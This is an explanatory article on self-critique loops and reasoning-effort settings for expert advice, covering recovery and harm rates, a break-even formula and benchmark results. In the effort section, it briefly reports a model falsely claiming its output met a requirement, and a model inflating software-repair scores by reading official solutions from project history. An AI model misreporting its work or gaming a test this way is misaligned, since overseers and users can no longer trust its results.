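# Self-critique loops for expert advice: drafting, reviewing and revising with a language model

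## What a critique loop is and where the idea came from

In a self-critique loop, a language model writes a draft, then a list of the draft's faults (the critique), then a new version that responds to the list (the revision). One critique and one revision make a cycle, and a user can run as many cycles as time and budget allow. People use these loops for essays, computer code and expert advice, meaning the kind of answer that a doctor, lawyer or accountant gives to a client with a particular problem.

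A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue text. It answers a question piece by piece, computing each piece from all the text before it. A session is one conversation with a model, and the model can use only the text in that session. According to *Understanding the context window*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, the input at each turn consists of the whole earlier conversation plus the new message. In a same-session review, the user asks for a critique in the conversation that produced the draft, so the model works from the question, the draft and every remark made along the way. In a fresh-session review, the user pastes the draft into a new conversation, and the model has nothing else from the earlier one unless the user includes it.

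Many current models also write working notes, called reasoning text, before they answer. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of technical documentation, Claude uses these notes to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and drop the approaches that fail. Users see at most a summary of the notes, which a different model writes. Users cannot switch the notes off on several of the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, but they can use an effort setting to raise or lower the amount of work the model does. So a first draft from such a model may already have gone through some checking before anyone asks for a critique.

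### One cycle on a tenant's question

Suppose a tenant moved out of a flat six weeks ago. The landlord has kept the whole $1,200 deposit "for cleaning and repainting", and the tenant asks a model how to get it back.

The draft confidently states that the landlord had 30 days to return the money and has missed the deadline. It also states that repainting is ordinary wear and tear, which a landlord cannot charge for, and that the tenant should demand the full $1,200 in writing and go to small claims court if the landlord refuses.

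The model lists four faults when asked for a critique. The 30-day deadline depends on local law, and the tenant didn't say where the flat is. The draft doesn't address the cleaning charge, which may be fair if the tenant left the place dirty. It also leaves out the evidence that would settle the dispute, such as the move-in inventory, dated photographs and an itemised list of deductions. Its tone is too blunt for a tenant who may need a reference from this landlord.

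The revision opens with a question about where the flat is. It covers repainting and cleaning separately, explains what evidence the tenant should collect and suggests a more polite first letter.

Most readers would prefer the revision, but the model still lacks the correct deadline. The critique only identified that the draft had no basis for stating one. If the model had objected in its critique that repainting counts as damage, it might have dropped a sound point from the revision. Researchers measure these outcomes separately, as a recovery rate (the share of wrong answers that a revision makes right) and a harm rate (the share of right answers that it makes wrong).

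### Why advice is harder to check than an exam answer

The tenant's message leaves out the location, the wording of the lease and the state of the walls, whereas an exam question normally contains the facts needed to answer it and has a right answer written in advance. Professionals face the same gaps when they consult each other. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a medical test from 100 real written consultations between physicians and specialists, because such messages contain the uncertainty, missing context and distracting detail that editors remove from textbook cases.

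There is also more than one good answer. One housing adviser would send the tenant's demand letter today, while another would first ask for the itemised list. To account for this, Wu and colleagues had specialists rate 4,249 possible actions across their cases and marked some as acceptable alternatives. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online medical consultations, a model turns the physician's actual reply into a checklist of separate criteria for the case, and physicians then correct the checklist. The reply itself is not used as an answer key because several replies may be clinically appropriate.

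An answer can also cause harm by what it leaves out. Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources. Following the worst system's recommendations risked severe harm in 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors across the systems. *IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from omissions separately from harm from wrong recommendations. The six models tested averaged between 0.79 and 2.28 for omissions, and none scored above 0.61 for wrong recommendations. Opus, the model that did the scoring, also received the lowest omission score, so the ranking of the models is less trustworthy than the gap between the two kinds of harm.

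Omissions are especially hard for a critique loop to catch. A reviewer can read a false sentence and doubt it, but to notice that the tenant's draft never mentions an itemised list, the reviewer must already know that such a list matters.

### Three procedures that share a name

Researchers use the term "self-correction" for quite different procedures. In unaided self-correction, a model revises its own answer with no new information from sources, tools, people or other models. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) named this "intrinsic" self-correction in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. The deposit example is one case of it.

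If the tenant pastes in the local statute, or a housing lawyer comments on the draft, the model revises with external feedback, which is outside information that bears on whether the draft is right. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the research and found wide agreement that models can correct an answer when they get reliable feedback. Models had more trouble producing that feedback unaided. Kamoi and colleagues also warn that experiments can overstate the benefit of review. A model that can look up the statute while reviewing could usually have looked it up before drafting, so an experiment that allows the search only at the review stage will attribute to the review a gain that came from the search.

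The third procedure takes place inside one long stretch of reasoning, before the user sees any answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined it in eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, with 3,427 solutions from each model. They found the first candidate answer in each reasoning text and studied everything after it. Over 90% of the later re-examinations left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. This checking took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

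Checks made before the model finishes its answer seem to help more. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that when a model stopped to verify a single intermediate step and corrected it, the share of such steps that were right rose from 64% to 84%. This is consistent with Kang and colleagues' result, because they counted only what came after a complete answer. By then the model has usually settled on its answer, which is discouraging for anyone planning to ask the same model for a critique right afterward.

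### Two findings from 2023

Aman Madaan and colleagues introduced the best-known form of the loop, Self-Refine, in 2023. They compared it to a person who quickly writes a brusque email, rereads it and softens it. Using separate prompts, the same model writes an answer, gives feedback on it and revises it, then repeats the last two steps. The method needs no extra training. They applied it to mathematics, code and dialogue, among other tasks, and reported better output.

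One task was to write a coherent text that used all of 20 to 30 given concepts. The score, which was the share of concepts that appeared, rose from 44.0% in the first answer to 67.0% after the loop. Other groups also reported gains on reasoning that year. Geunwoo Kim and colleagues used a similar loop and gained about 7% on school mathematics and around 15% on common-sense questions.

Huang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, reran several of these experiments. They used GSM8K (school mathematics problems in words), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts, here answered from memory). After the model's first answer, they asked it to review that answer and then answer again, for at most two cycles. In one version, they used the answer key to decide when to stop, as in the earlier studies. In the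 other, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | First answer | One unaided cycle | Two unaided cycles | Answer key decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
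| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |

The last column explains most of the disagreement about reasoning. When an answer key stops the loop at a right answer, right answers are never revised, so accuracy can rise but cannot fall. On multiple-choice questions, the model also gets another try only when its last choice was wrong, so even switching to another option at random will sometimes raise the score. GPT-3.5 scored 89.7% on CommonSenseQA with the key, which nobody advising the tenant would have, and 41.8% without it.

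Some of the individual figures are uncertain because Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on small samples of 200 questions (100 for HotpotQA). The first drop on GSM8K amounts to eight questions. The wording of the review request also mattered. In the GPT-3.5 mathematics runs, they told the model to "find problems with your answer", which assumes there are some. With a later model, GPT-4-Turbo, three more neutral wordings lowered the GSM8K score by between 0.5 and 3.5 points after one cycle. None of the wordings produced a gain on either of the tests where they were tried. Llama 2, an open model, did much worse than the GPT models. With one of the same prompts, its GSM8K score fell from 62.0% to 36.5% after two cycles.

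Self-Refine's concept-coverage task had no answer key, so its gain needs another explanation. Huang and colleagues noticed that the original first prompt did not clearly tell the model to use every concept. That requirement became clear only at the feedback stage. When they added a sentence to the first prompt asking for all the concepts, the first answer alone reached 81.8% coverage, compared with 67.0% for the original loop. Running the loop on this better draft lowered coverage to 75.1%. Kamoi and colleagues found the same kind of problem in Self-Refine's mathematics, coding and dialogue experiments, where the first-answer prompts contained weak instructions or unsuitable examples and the later prompts did not.

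Both groups can still be right about what they measured. Madaan and colleagues showed that a loop improves a draft when the draft misses a requirement that the model can check by rereading, such as a word it had to include. Huang and colleagues showed that models are poor judges of their own reasoning. They limited their conclusion to reasoning and allowed that a loop may well help with style or safety, where a model can tell a good response from a bad one. Kamoi and colleagues also found that unaided correction worked in a few favourable tasks, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately.

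Advice can contain both kinds of fault. Checking whether the tenant's draft asks for the location, covers both charges and keeps a civil tone is like the concept-coverage task. Checking whether the landlord had 30 days is more like solving a mathematics problem without an answer key, and the 2023 results give no reason to expect an unaided cycle to help with that. They also suggest that putting every known requirement into the prompt for the draft is a simpler first step.

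A loop can still make answers worse when the task calls for judgement. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, gave people and five models the same two-pass test, which in effect tests the email analogy. One task was to estimate, from the text of a film review, the score out of ten that the reviewer had given. All five models did worse after seeing their own first estimates, with squared error rising by between 5% and 29%, while people's error fell by about 18%. On multiple-choice mathematics, the models' accuracy barely changed, while people's rose from 83.0% to 88.0%. People had more room to improve on the film reviews, and even their revised estimates were less accurate than the first estimates of four of the five models, but they were better at judging which answers to change.

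Researchers have since moved from studying whether unaided revision helps to studying when it does. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found large and consistent gains on logic problems whose answers a model can test against explicit constraints. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) compared 29 openly downloadable models and treated each revision as a gamble that could correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one.

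## Deciding whether a second pass is worth running

Whether a second pass is worth running depends on how often it corrects wrong answers, how often it spoils right ones and how often the first draft is right. Researchers usually study this with questions that have one correct answer, because each answer can then be marked right or wrong before and after revision, which leaves only four possible outcomes.

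### The break-even point

Accuracy changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. Call the accuracy of the first drafts A. Wrong drafts are then 1 − A of the total, and the revision corrects a share of them equal to the recovery rate. It also spoils a share of the right drafts equal to the harm rate. Therefore:

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate

Gains and losses cancel out when (1 − A) × recovery rate equals A × harm rate. Solving for A gives:

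break-even accuracy = recovery rate ÷ (recovery rate + harm rate)

Revision raises accuracy when the first drafts are below this point and lowers it when they are above.

Suppose a revision corrects 35% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. The break-even accuracy is 35 ÷ 40, or 87.5%. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, the revision corrects 14 of the 40 wrong answers and spoils 3 of the 60 right ones, so the score rises to 71. If the model starts with 95 right, the revision corrects on average 1.75 of the 5 wrong answers and spoils 4.75 of the right ones, so the score falls to 92.

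Revision is much harder to justify when the first drafts are already good. Reitich (2026) calculated in *Correction and Corruption* that, to break even at 75% accuracy, the recovery rate (the share of wrong answers that revision corrects) must be three times the harm rate (the share of right answers that it spoils). At 95% accuracy, it must be 19 times the harm rate, so a revision that spoils more than one in 19 right answers will lower the score even if it corrects every wrong answer.

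Correcting errors may also get harder as models improve, presumably because the errors that remain are the difficult ones. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% and a Claude model 29.1%. With DeepSeek's figures, revision lowers accuracy if it spoils more than about 1.1% of right answers. When Tao and colleagues gave their multiple-choice mathematics test to two newer models, a second look reduced accuracy slightly, from 96.8% to 96.4% for GPT-5-mini and from 84.2% to 83.1% for GPT-5.2.

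Overall scores from before and after a revision aren't enough to work out how often the model corrects wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's score on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 191 to 183 out of 200. Reitich pointed out that the model could have corrected none of its nine wrong answers and spoiled eight right ones, or corrected all nine and spoiled 17. Anyone who wants to know the two rates has to record whether each answer was right before and after the revision.

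### Repeating the cycle

If the two rates stay the same, you can apply the formula again to the new accuracy. With a 35% recovery rate and a 5% harm rate, the percentage of right answers changes as follows.

| First draft | After one cycle | After two cycles | After three cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 71 | 77.6 | 81.6 |
| 95 | 92 | 90.2 | 89.1 |

Both rows move towards 87.5%, and each cycle removes 40% of the remaining distance. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, worked out the general rule. If B is the break-even accuracy, then:

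accuracy after t cycles = B − (1 − recovery rate − harm rate)^t × (B − A)

So the first draft affects how much accuracy changes over the rounds, but not where it ends up. Yang and colleagues tested this by replacing the first answers of Llama3-8B, a small open model, so that 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of them were right. Accuracy converged on the same value each time. They also used the rates measured in a single round to predict accuracy over five rounds, and the predictions closely matched the results in various combinations drawn from eight models and eight tests.

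The rule assumes constant rates, and Yang and colleagues found nearly constant rates for Llama3-8B. But their procedure made that more likely, because each round's prompt contained only the question and the latest answer. In a same-session review, the context also contains every earlier draft and critique, so the rates may differ between the first revision and the third.

The assumption can also fail if some questions' answers are easier to correct than others. A 35% recovery rate could mean that every wrong answer has a 35% chance of correction in each cycle, or that the model always corrects 35% of its wrong answers and never corrects the rest. In the second case, a second cycle would correct none of the remaining original errors. Most sets of questions probably fall between the two, so the worked example probably overstates the gains from later cycles for the model that starts at 60%.

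The rates also depend on the mix of questions. Reitich measured them on arithmetic problems of five difficulty levels, using a model that solved each problem again after seeing another model's solution. The rates predicted accuracy on new problems to within 0.8 percentage points on average when the mix stayed the same. When Reitich gave more weight to a single level in the new problems, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8 points. Someone who measured a loop on routine tenancy questions should therefore expect different rates on unusual ones.

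### Recovery and harm in 29 models

Zhang tested unaided self-correction in 29 open models on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), GSM8K and Corr2Cause (questions about whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim). Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

The table shows the number of answers with each outcome for four of these models. The break-even figures follow from the formula above.

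| Model and test | Stayed right | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Stayed wrong | First-draft accuracy | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Break-even | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 186 | 44 | 381 | 708 | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 64.6% | +25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 2,762 | 159 | 122 | 227 | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 86.5% | −1.1 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 2,767 | 40 | 96 | 367 | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 93.6% | +1.7 |
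| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 1,005 | 44 | 130 | 140 | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92.0% | +6.5 |

The two Llama models had the same recovery rate, but the smaller one changed a much larger share of its right answers to wrong ones. It started with so few right answers that it still gained 25.5 points, while the larger one lost 1.1. Olmo corrected fewer of its errors than Llama-3.1-70B on the same test but did better overall because it rarely changed a right answer.

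The large gain for Llama-3.1-8B calls for caution. Its first score of 17.4% is very low for GSM8K, on which GPT-3.5 scored 75.9% in Huang and colleagues' 2023 experiments. Even Llama-3.1-70B scored only 35.5% in Zhang's study, which suggests that the test procedure lowered the first scores. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) describes one way this can happen. If a scoring program can't read a first answer because of its format but can read the second, the score rises as if the model had corrected its reasoning. The paper attributes most of the apparent self-correction in models with up to about 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to such format changes. Llama-3.1-8B, with about 8 billion, is in that range. Zhang also warns that unreadable answers can distort the counts.

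Zhang's records have other gaps. Zhang could recheck only two results answer by answer, both on GSM8K. In one of them, OLMo-3-7B got the same 533 answers right before and after revision, partly because the procedure kept the first answer by default in 432 cases where the model gave no explicit verdict. An older set of plots shows Llama-3.1-70B falling from about 35.5% to 8.3% on GSM8K, whereas the main tables show a rise to 36.1%, and Zhang could not establish how the two runs are related. The study also left out the leading commercial models. It is good evidence that results vary widely, but its figures for any one model are less certain.

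### How the request changes the rates

In a separate experiment on BoolQ, Zhang gave 11 models five review instructions while keeping their first answers fixed. The neutral instruction was to double-check the answer and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Two others pushed the model harder to keep its answer, and two pushed it to switch. Average accuracy fell with all five, but least with the neutral one. The more forceful instructions to switch produced more corrections, but the number of spoiled answers rose by more.

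Yang and colleagues found a similar problem when they added the question "Are you sure?" to the prompt. Llama3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell with repeated revision and settled below its starting point. In terms of the formula, the question raised the harm rate so much that the break-even point fell below the model's first-draft accuracy.

Tao and colleagues' main instruction was to agree or disagree with an earlier answer, and that wording may itself invite changes. When they reran the film-rating task and told the models to revise only after identifying a specific error, the models changed far fewer ratings and lost less accuracy, but still lost some. A sensible critique request therefore asks for specific faults with reasons and allows the model to report that it found none.

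### Which tasks gained

Stav and colleagues tested five models (counting two Gemini models as one) on tasks they chose because a second pass might help. The largest gains came on satisfiability problems, which ask for a set of true-or-false values that meets every condition in a logical formula. Such a set is hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%. The second pass made right answers wrong in at most 2.1% of all cases, and never for Claude Haiku 4.5. A correct solution passes every check, so a review should rarely lead to a change.

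Results were mixed on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. The average changes in accuracy across the models on some of these tasks were as follows.

| Task | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Logic puzzles about who lives where ("zebra puzzles") | +16.2 |
| Working out who is lying | +13.4 |
| Calculations with dates and times | +12.7 |
| Counting objects | +10.1 |
| Questions about sport | −2.5 |
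| Recognising sarcasm | −3.4 |
| Recommending films | −4.3 |

Stav and colleagues attribute this pattern to how easily a model can check an answer and how much reasoning the task needs. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 score each task on both qualities and compared the scores with the gains. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly, was 0.65 for ease of checking and 0.54 for reasoning. Tasks that scored low on both tended to gain nothing or lose accuracy.

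On these 23 tasks, the first prompt described the model as a "precise short-answer engine" or told it to choose one letter, while the revision prompt said it could think step by step. Some of the gain on logic puzzles may therefore have come from step-by-step reasoning, which the user could have allowed in the first prompt. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, a comparison of correction methods, supports this concern. Asking for step-by-step reasoning alone gave competitive accuracy with less computation, and models already trained to reason at length gained little from extra correction.

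Gains on very hard questions can also be misleading. On 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic knowledge, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 22 right at first and 27 after revision, an increase that was not statistically significant. It kept only 5 of its original 22 right answers but gained 22 new ones. The score could rise despite those losses because there were 178 wrong answers to correct.

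Claude Haiku 4.5 also revised too much in a version of the word game Codenames, where one player gives a clue linking several words. It replaced its first clue 98.7% of the time, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other models improved on this game, so the problem was how Haiku 4.5 handled the task. Still, if a reviewer rewrites nearly everything, you can't learn much about the quality of a draft from the reviewer's changes.

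To correct a wrong answer, a model has to notice the error and then find a better answer. Tao and colleagues measured these steps separately. On mathematics, models changed wrong answers between about 3 and 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to notice errors. On film ratings, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6. The researchers then told the models which mathematics answers were wrong. Picking at random from the three remaining options would have corrected 33% of them. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41%, but Llama-3.1-405B and Mistral Large corrected only 17%.

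Instead of asking a model to review its first answer, a user can ask it to answer again without seeing that answer, so Tao and colleagues compared the two. On mathematics, reviewing was no better than starting again for any of the five models, and it was significantly worse for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On film ratings, it was worse for all five. The only significant gain from reviewing was 1.8 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on questions about the order of events.

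### Revising only some answers

If revision makes a model's right answers wrong mainly in certain situations, a user might keep most of the benefit of revision by skipping it in those situations. Zhang tested this with a gate, a small program that decides whether to revise the first answer based on signals such as the model's confidence and whether the answer has the expected format. Zhang compared the gate with always revising and never revising.

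The gate did best on BoolQ, where it beat both never revising and always revising for 19 of the 25 models with a gate result. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% with revision every time and 86.0% with the gate. Many of the other differences were less than one point. On GSM8K the gate beat both alternatives for only 5 of 28 models, and on Corr2Cause for 5 of 25. Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.6% on GSM8K with the gate, only slightly above the 43.0% it scored with revision every time.

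A gate can also block useful revisions. Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7% on Corr2Cause when it revised every answer, but stayed at 56.1% with the gate. Zhang treats all the gate results as exploratory because the surviving records don't show that every gate was tested on questions not used to build it.

Reitich tried the simpler rule of revising only when the break-even formula predicts a gain. In one arithmetic experiment, showing a model another model's solution cut its accuracy from 84.9% to 64.9%. Rates measured on earlier problems predicted a loss at every difficulty level, so the rule never used the other model's solution and avoided the loss. The rule worked here because showing the other solution was plainly harmful. On GSM8K, where the groups differed less, the rule's predicted gains and losses were small. Reitich had also chosen how to group the questions after trying six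 options on the same data.

A second pass can do more harm when the reviewer has poor sources. *Return or Revise?* (2026) studied questions where a model revises its draft after a search. When none of the passages found contained a known correct answer, revision made 16.5% to 21.1% of correct drafts wrong. When at least three passages contained one, the range was 2.2% to 2.7%. In one case, the model changed a correct answer of 1947 to 2015 after the search returned pages about sports teams from 2015 to 2018. Users who don't know the answer can't count the passages that contain it, but they can check whether the sources address the question before letting the model use them to revise the draft.

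### Applying the formula to advice

These experiments used short answers and games, and none measured recovery and harm in professional advice. Advice can also mix many right and wrong statements, but the formula still works if someone judges each one separately. Suppose the letter to the tenant contains 20 statements, 19 of them right, and the rates are 35% and 5% as before. On average, one revision would correct 0.35 wrong statements and spoil 0.95 right ones. It might still add something important that the draft left out, which this count doesn't include.

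The formula also treats a correction and a spoiled answer as equally important. In advice they may not be, for example when the revision changes a correct drug dose. Zhang includes a weight for this in a more general version of the formula but did not test different values. If a spoiled answer does three times as much damage as a correction does good, the break-even accuracy becomes:

recovery rate ÷ (recovery rate + 3 × harm rate)

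With 35% recovery and 5% harm, it falls from 87.5% to 70%.

Unlike an automatic loop, a person reading the advice can compare the draft with the revision and accept changes one at a time. The second pass still has to be run, but this can prevent some of the harm. The tenant could accept the new question about where the flat is. If the revision also dropped the point about repainting without giving a reason, the tenant could keep the original wording until they had checked the local rules.

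## How long to let the model reason before it answers

A model that writes reasoning text can do some of the critiquing and revising before the user sees a draft. A user who wants better advice can therefore raise the effort setting, run a separate review or do both.

### What happens during extended reasoning

Once a model has written down an intermediate result, every later step can use it. On the tenant's question, a model that reasons little may state the first deadline it recalls, 30 days, and build the whole answer on it. With more reasoning, it might write that six weeks is 42 days and that the landlord is therefore late. It might then check that conclusion, note that deadlines differ from place to place, and replace the claim with a question about where the flat is. The first draft would then contain a correction that otherwise took a critique and a revision.

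Wrong turns stay in the text too, and later steps can build on them just as easily.

Raising the effort setting mostly makes a model reason for longer. It doesn't simply tell the model to check more, and it doesn't guarantee a better answer to a particular question. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways developers produce the settings. OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss to follow effort keywords, Qwen3 has its reasoning cut off at a limit, and the developers of Kimi K3 penalised attempts that went over a budget during training. The names of the settings also aren't comparable between models. "High" is the second-highest setting tested for Kimi K3 but the lowest one with reasoning for GLM-5.2.

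Higher effort leads to more checking when a model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. Sun and colleagues had a model label the steps in such work and counted the checks. On command-line tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved at both its lowest and highest labelled effort settings, the average number of checks rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On tasks that it failed at both settings, the average rose only from 4.3 to 5.5. Much of the extra checking therefore went into tasks that the model also solved with fewer checks.

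A model can also check its work against the wrong standard. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol reported at its highest effort setting that its result met a numerical requirement, but the outside test showed that it didn't. The model's low-effort attempt passed the same test.

A separate review starts from a finished draft and gives the user a list of its faults. The user can compare the two versions, decide what the reviewer sees, add a source or choose a different model. An effort setting offers none of this. The user gets only the final answer and perhaps a summary of the reasoning, and can't tell whether the extra work changed anything. Sun and colleagues compare that work to what economists call a credence good, a service whose buyer can't judge how much of it was necessary even after receiving it.

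### Where more effort helps

Some of the largest gains come from long tasks with many steps that depend on each other. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 210 data-analysis tasks at a simulated food delivery company. A model has to find the relevant records among 235 tables, analyse them and act on the result, for example by banning fraudulent accounts. A program then scores the consequences, with 100 as the best score.

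Moving Claude Opus 5.5 from low to medium reasoning effort raised its average score by 17.0 points. The next two steps, to high and then to extra-high, added 5.9 and 4.0. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 14.9 points from medium to high and another 11.5 from high to extra-high. The GPT-6 models also improved at every step. Gemini 3.8 Flash gained 8.6 points from low to medium and Qwen 3.8 Max gained 5.2, but neither improved detectably after that. Each model attempted each task only once per setting, so the smaller gains are less certain than Opus's overall rise of almost 27 points.

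Even at the highest effort settings, many failures were careful answers to the wrong question. One group of tasks asked where to cut $9.6 million from courier bonuses. At extra-high effort, GPT-6 Astra cut the bonuses that bought the fewest hours of work. But the company paid bonuses to avoid more expensive surge pay, so the plan lost money. In other versions of the prompt, the researchers explained what the bonuses were for and mentioned that the company had randomly withheld some of them, which makes their effect easier to measure. These additions raised the average score across all models and settings from 18.5 to 61.7. A sentence about the client's goal may improve advice more than a higher effort setting.

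Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, examined which kinds of task gain most from longer reasoning. Their 820 problems rely mostly on widely available knowledge but combine several kinds of reasoning. In one, a historian asks which building hosted a meeting described in a letter dated 1955. The letterhead contains a ZIP code, and ZIP codes didn't exist until 1963, so the model should question the letter instead of naming a building. The researchers tested 11 models at several effort levels and placed every combination of model and level on one ability scale, where the published results span about three units. The table shows some of the average gains.

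| Kind of task | Low to medium effort | Medium to high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial and intuitive | +0.42 | about +0.1 |
| Quantitative reasoning | +0.37 | +0.22 |
| Logical reasoning | +0.31 | +0.26 |
| Following constraints | +0.17 | +0.21 |

Scores on world-knowledge questions rose only about 0.1 when reasoning effort went from medium to high. Gains also varied by model. Claude 4.6 Opus gained 0.92 from low to high, while GPT 5.4 Pro gained 0.012 from high to extra-high, well within the margin of error. These models are older than the best ones on Argo-Bench, so the pattern across tasks is probably more useful than the size of any one gain.

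Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, found a similar pattern on seven benchmarks. They compared models with and without reasoning and divided the gain in accuracy by the increase in text generated. Reasoning gave the best return on competition mathematics, where each step limits what can come next. It gave a poor return on MMLU-Pro, which mainly tests recall, because more reasoning can't reliably supply a fact the model doesn't know. All three work for Lenovo, which sells servers, but that matters more for the paper's comparison of cloud and in-house costs than for this result.

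A tax calculation with several thresholds and a timetable built from overlapping notice periods both resemble competition mathematics. Stating a local deadline for returning a deposit depends on recall, so it makes more sense to look the deadline up than to let the model reason for longer.

### Where more effort adds cost without a clear gain

Sun and colleagues tested eight models on four benchmarks and found that higher effort often raised average scores, though much less reliably at the top settings. The table shows the percentage of answers GPT-5.6 Sol got right or tasks it completed. The researchers left out its "max" setting because of the cost.

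| Test | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 55.3 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 82.4 | 91.0 | 90.7 | 92.3 | 93.1 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Pro) | 65.9 | 61.4 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 77.3 |
| The same repairs with known solutions removed | 43.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 | 61.4 | 59.1 |

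On mathematics and science, most of the gain came from using any reasoning at all. On software repairs, higher effort made GPT-5.6 Sol better at finding an existing solution, which is useful in some jobs, but not at working one out. Its score on the original tasks rose by about 16 points from low to extra-high effort, but the project files contained a history that could include the official solution. The model read that solution in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and in 75.0% at extra-high. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, it scored 59.1% at both settings.

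GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of the 89 command-line tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high. It gained five tasks that it had failed at high effort and lost eight that it had solved. Because the model attempted each task only once per setting, this drop is weak evidence that too much reasoning does harm. Suppose it had an 80% chance of solving every task at either setting. It would then succeed at high effort and fail at extra-high on 16% of tasks (0.8 × 0.2), and do the reverse equally often. On 89 tasks, that makes about 14 losses and 14 gains with no change in ability. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the expected numbers are smaller, but chance could still easily produce eight losses and five gains.

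Sun and colleagues make the same point. They also report that in another set of software tasks, with four attempts at each setting, such reversals happened about as often as chance would predict, though their appendix gives only the counts. Their results are good evidence that the top setting often adds little, but weak evidence that it lowers ability.

The extra cost is much clearer. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, though the increase was usually smaller. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the average cost of a software repair rose from $0.27 to $1.24, partly because the number of calls to the model rose from 14.7 to 28.4. Switching reasoning off didn't always save money, because some models then took many more steps. A single question about a deposit needs far fewer calls than a software repair, so these figures are only a rough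 guide to the cost of advice. When Sun and colleagues valued the user's waiting time at the average US wage, it made up 73% of the total cost of a repair at the highest setting.

Two more studies found little or no benefit from the upper settings. In *HEP-Ex-Bench*, Novák, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write programs to measure properties of the Higgs boson from simulated data. They scored each program as a percentage of an expert analysis. At low effort, no session scored above 11%. The averages at medium, high and max were 36%, 49% and 38%. They ran only three sessions per setting, and the medium scores ranged from 8% to 89%, so they couldn't distinguish the upper three settings from each other. A max session cost $69 on average, compared with $34 for a medium one. Two medium sessions may therefore be better value than one max session, if the user can tell which result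 is better.

*The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested judgement on 502 decisions taken from records of software and research work. Models had to choose the better of two directions without seeing what happened next. Moving from the lowest to the highest effort setting changed GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by −0.2 points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by +2.2. Both models reasoned longest about decisions where the deciding evidence, such as a test result, appeared only later in the work, and they got those wrong most often because reasoning couldn't supply that evidence. A model can't work out the tenant's missing location by reasoning either, but the tenant can provide it.

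### Raising effort only after a failed check

Since low effort is enough for many tasks, Sun and colleagues tried using high effort only where low effort had failed. The model first attempts the task at its lowest setting that includes reasoning, and an outside test checks the result. If the result fails, the model tries again at its highest setting, without seeing the first attempt.

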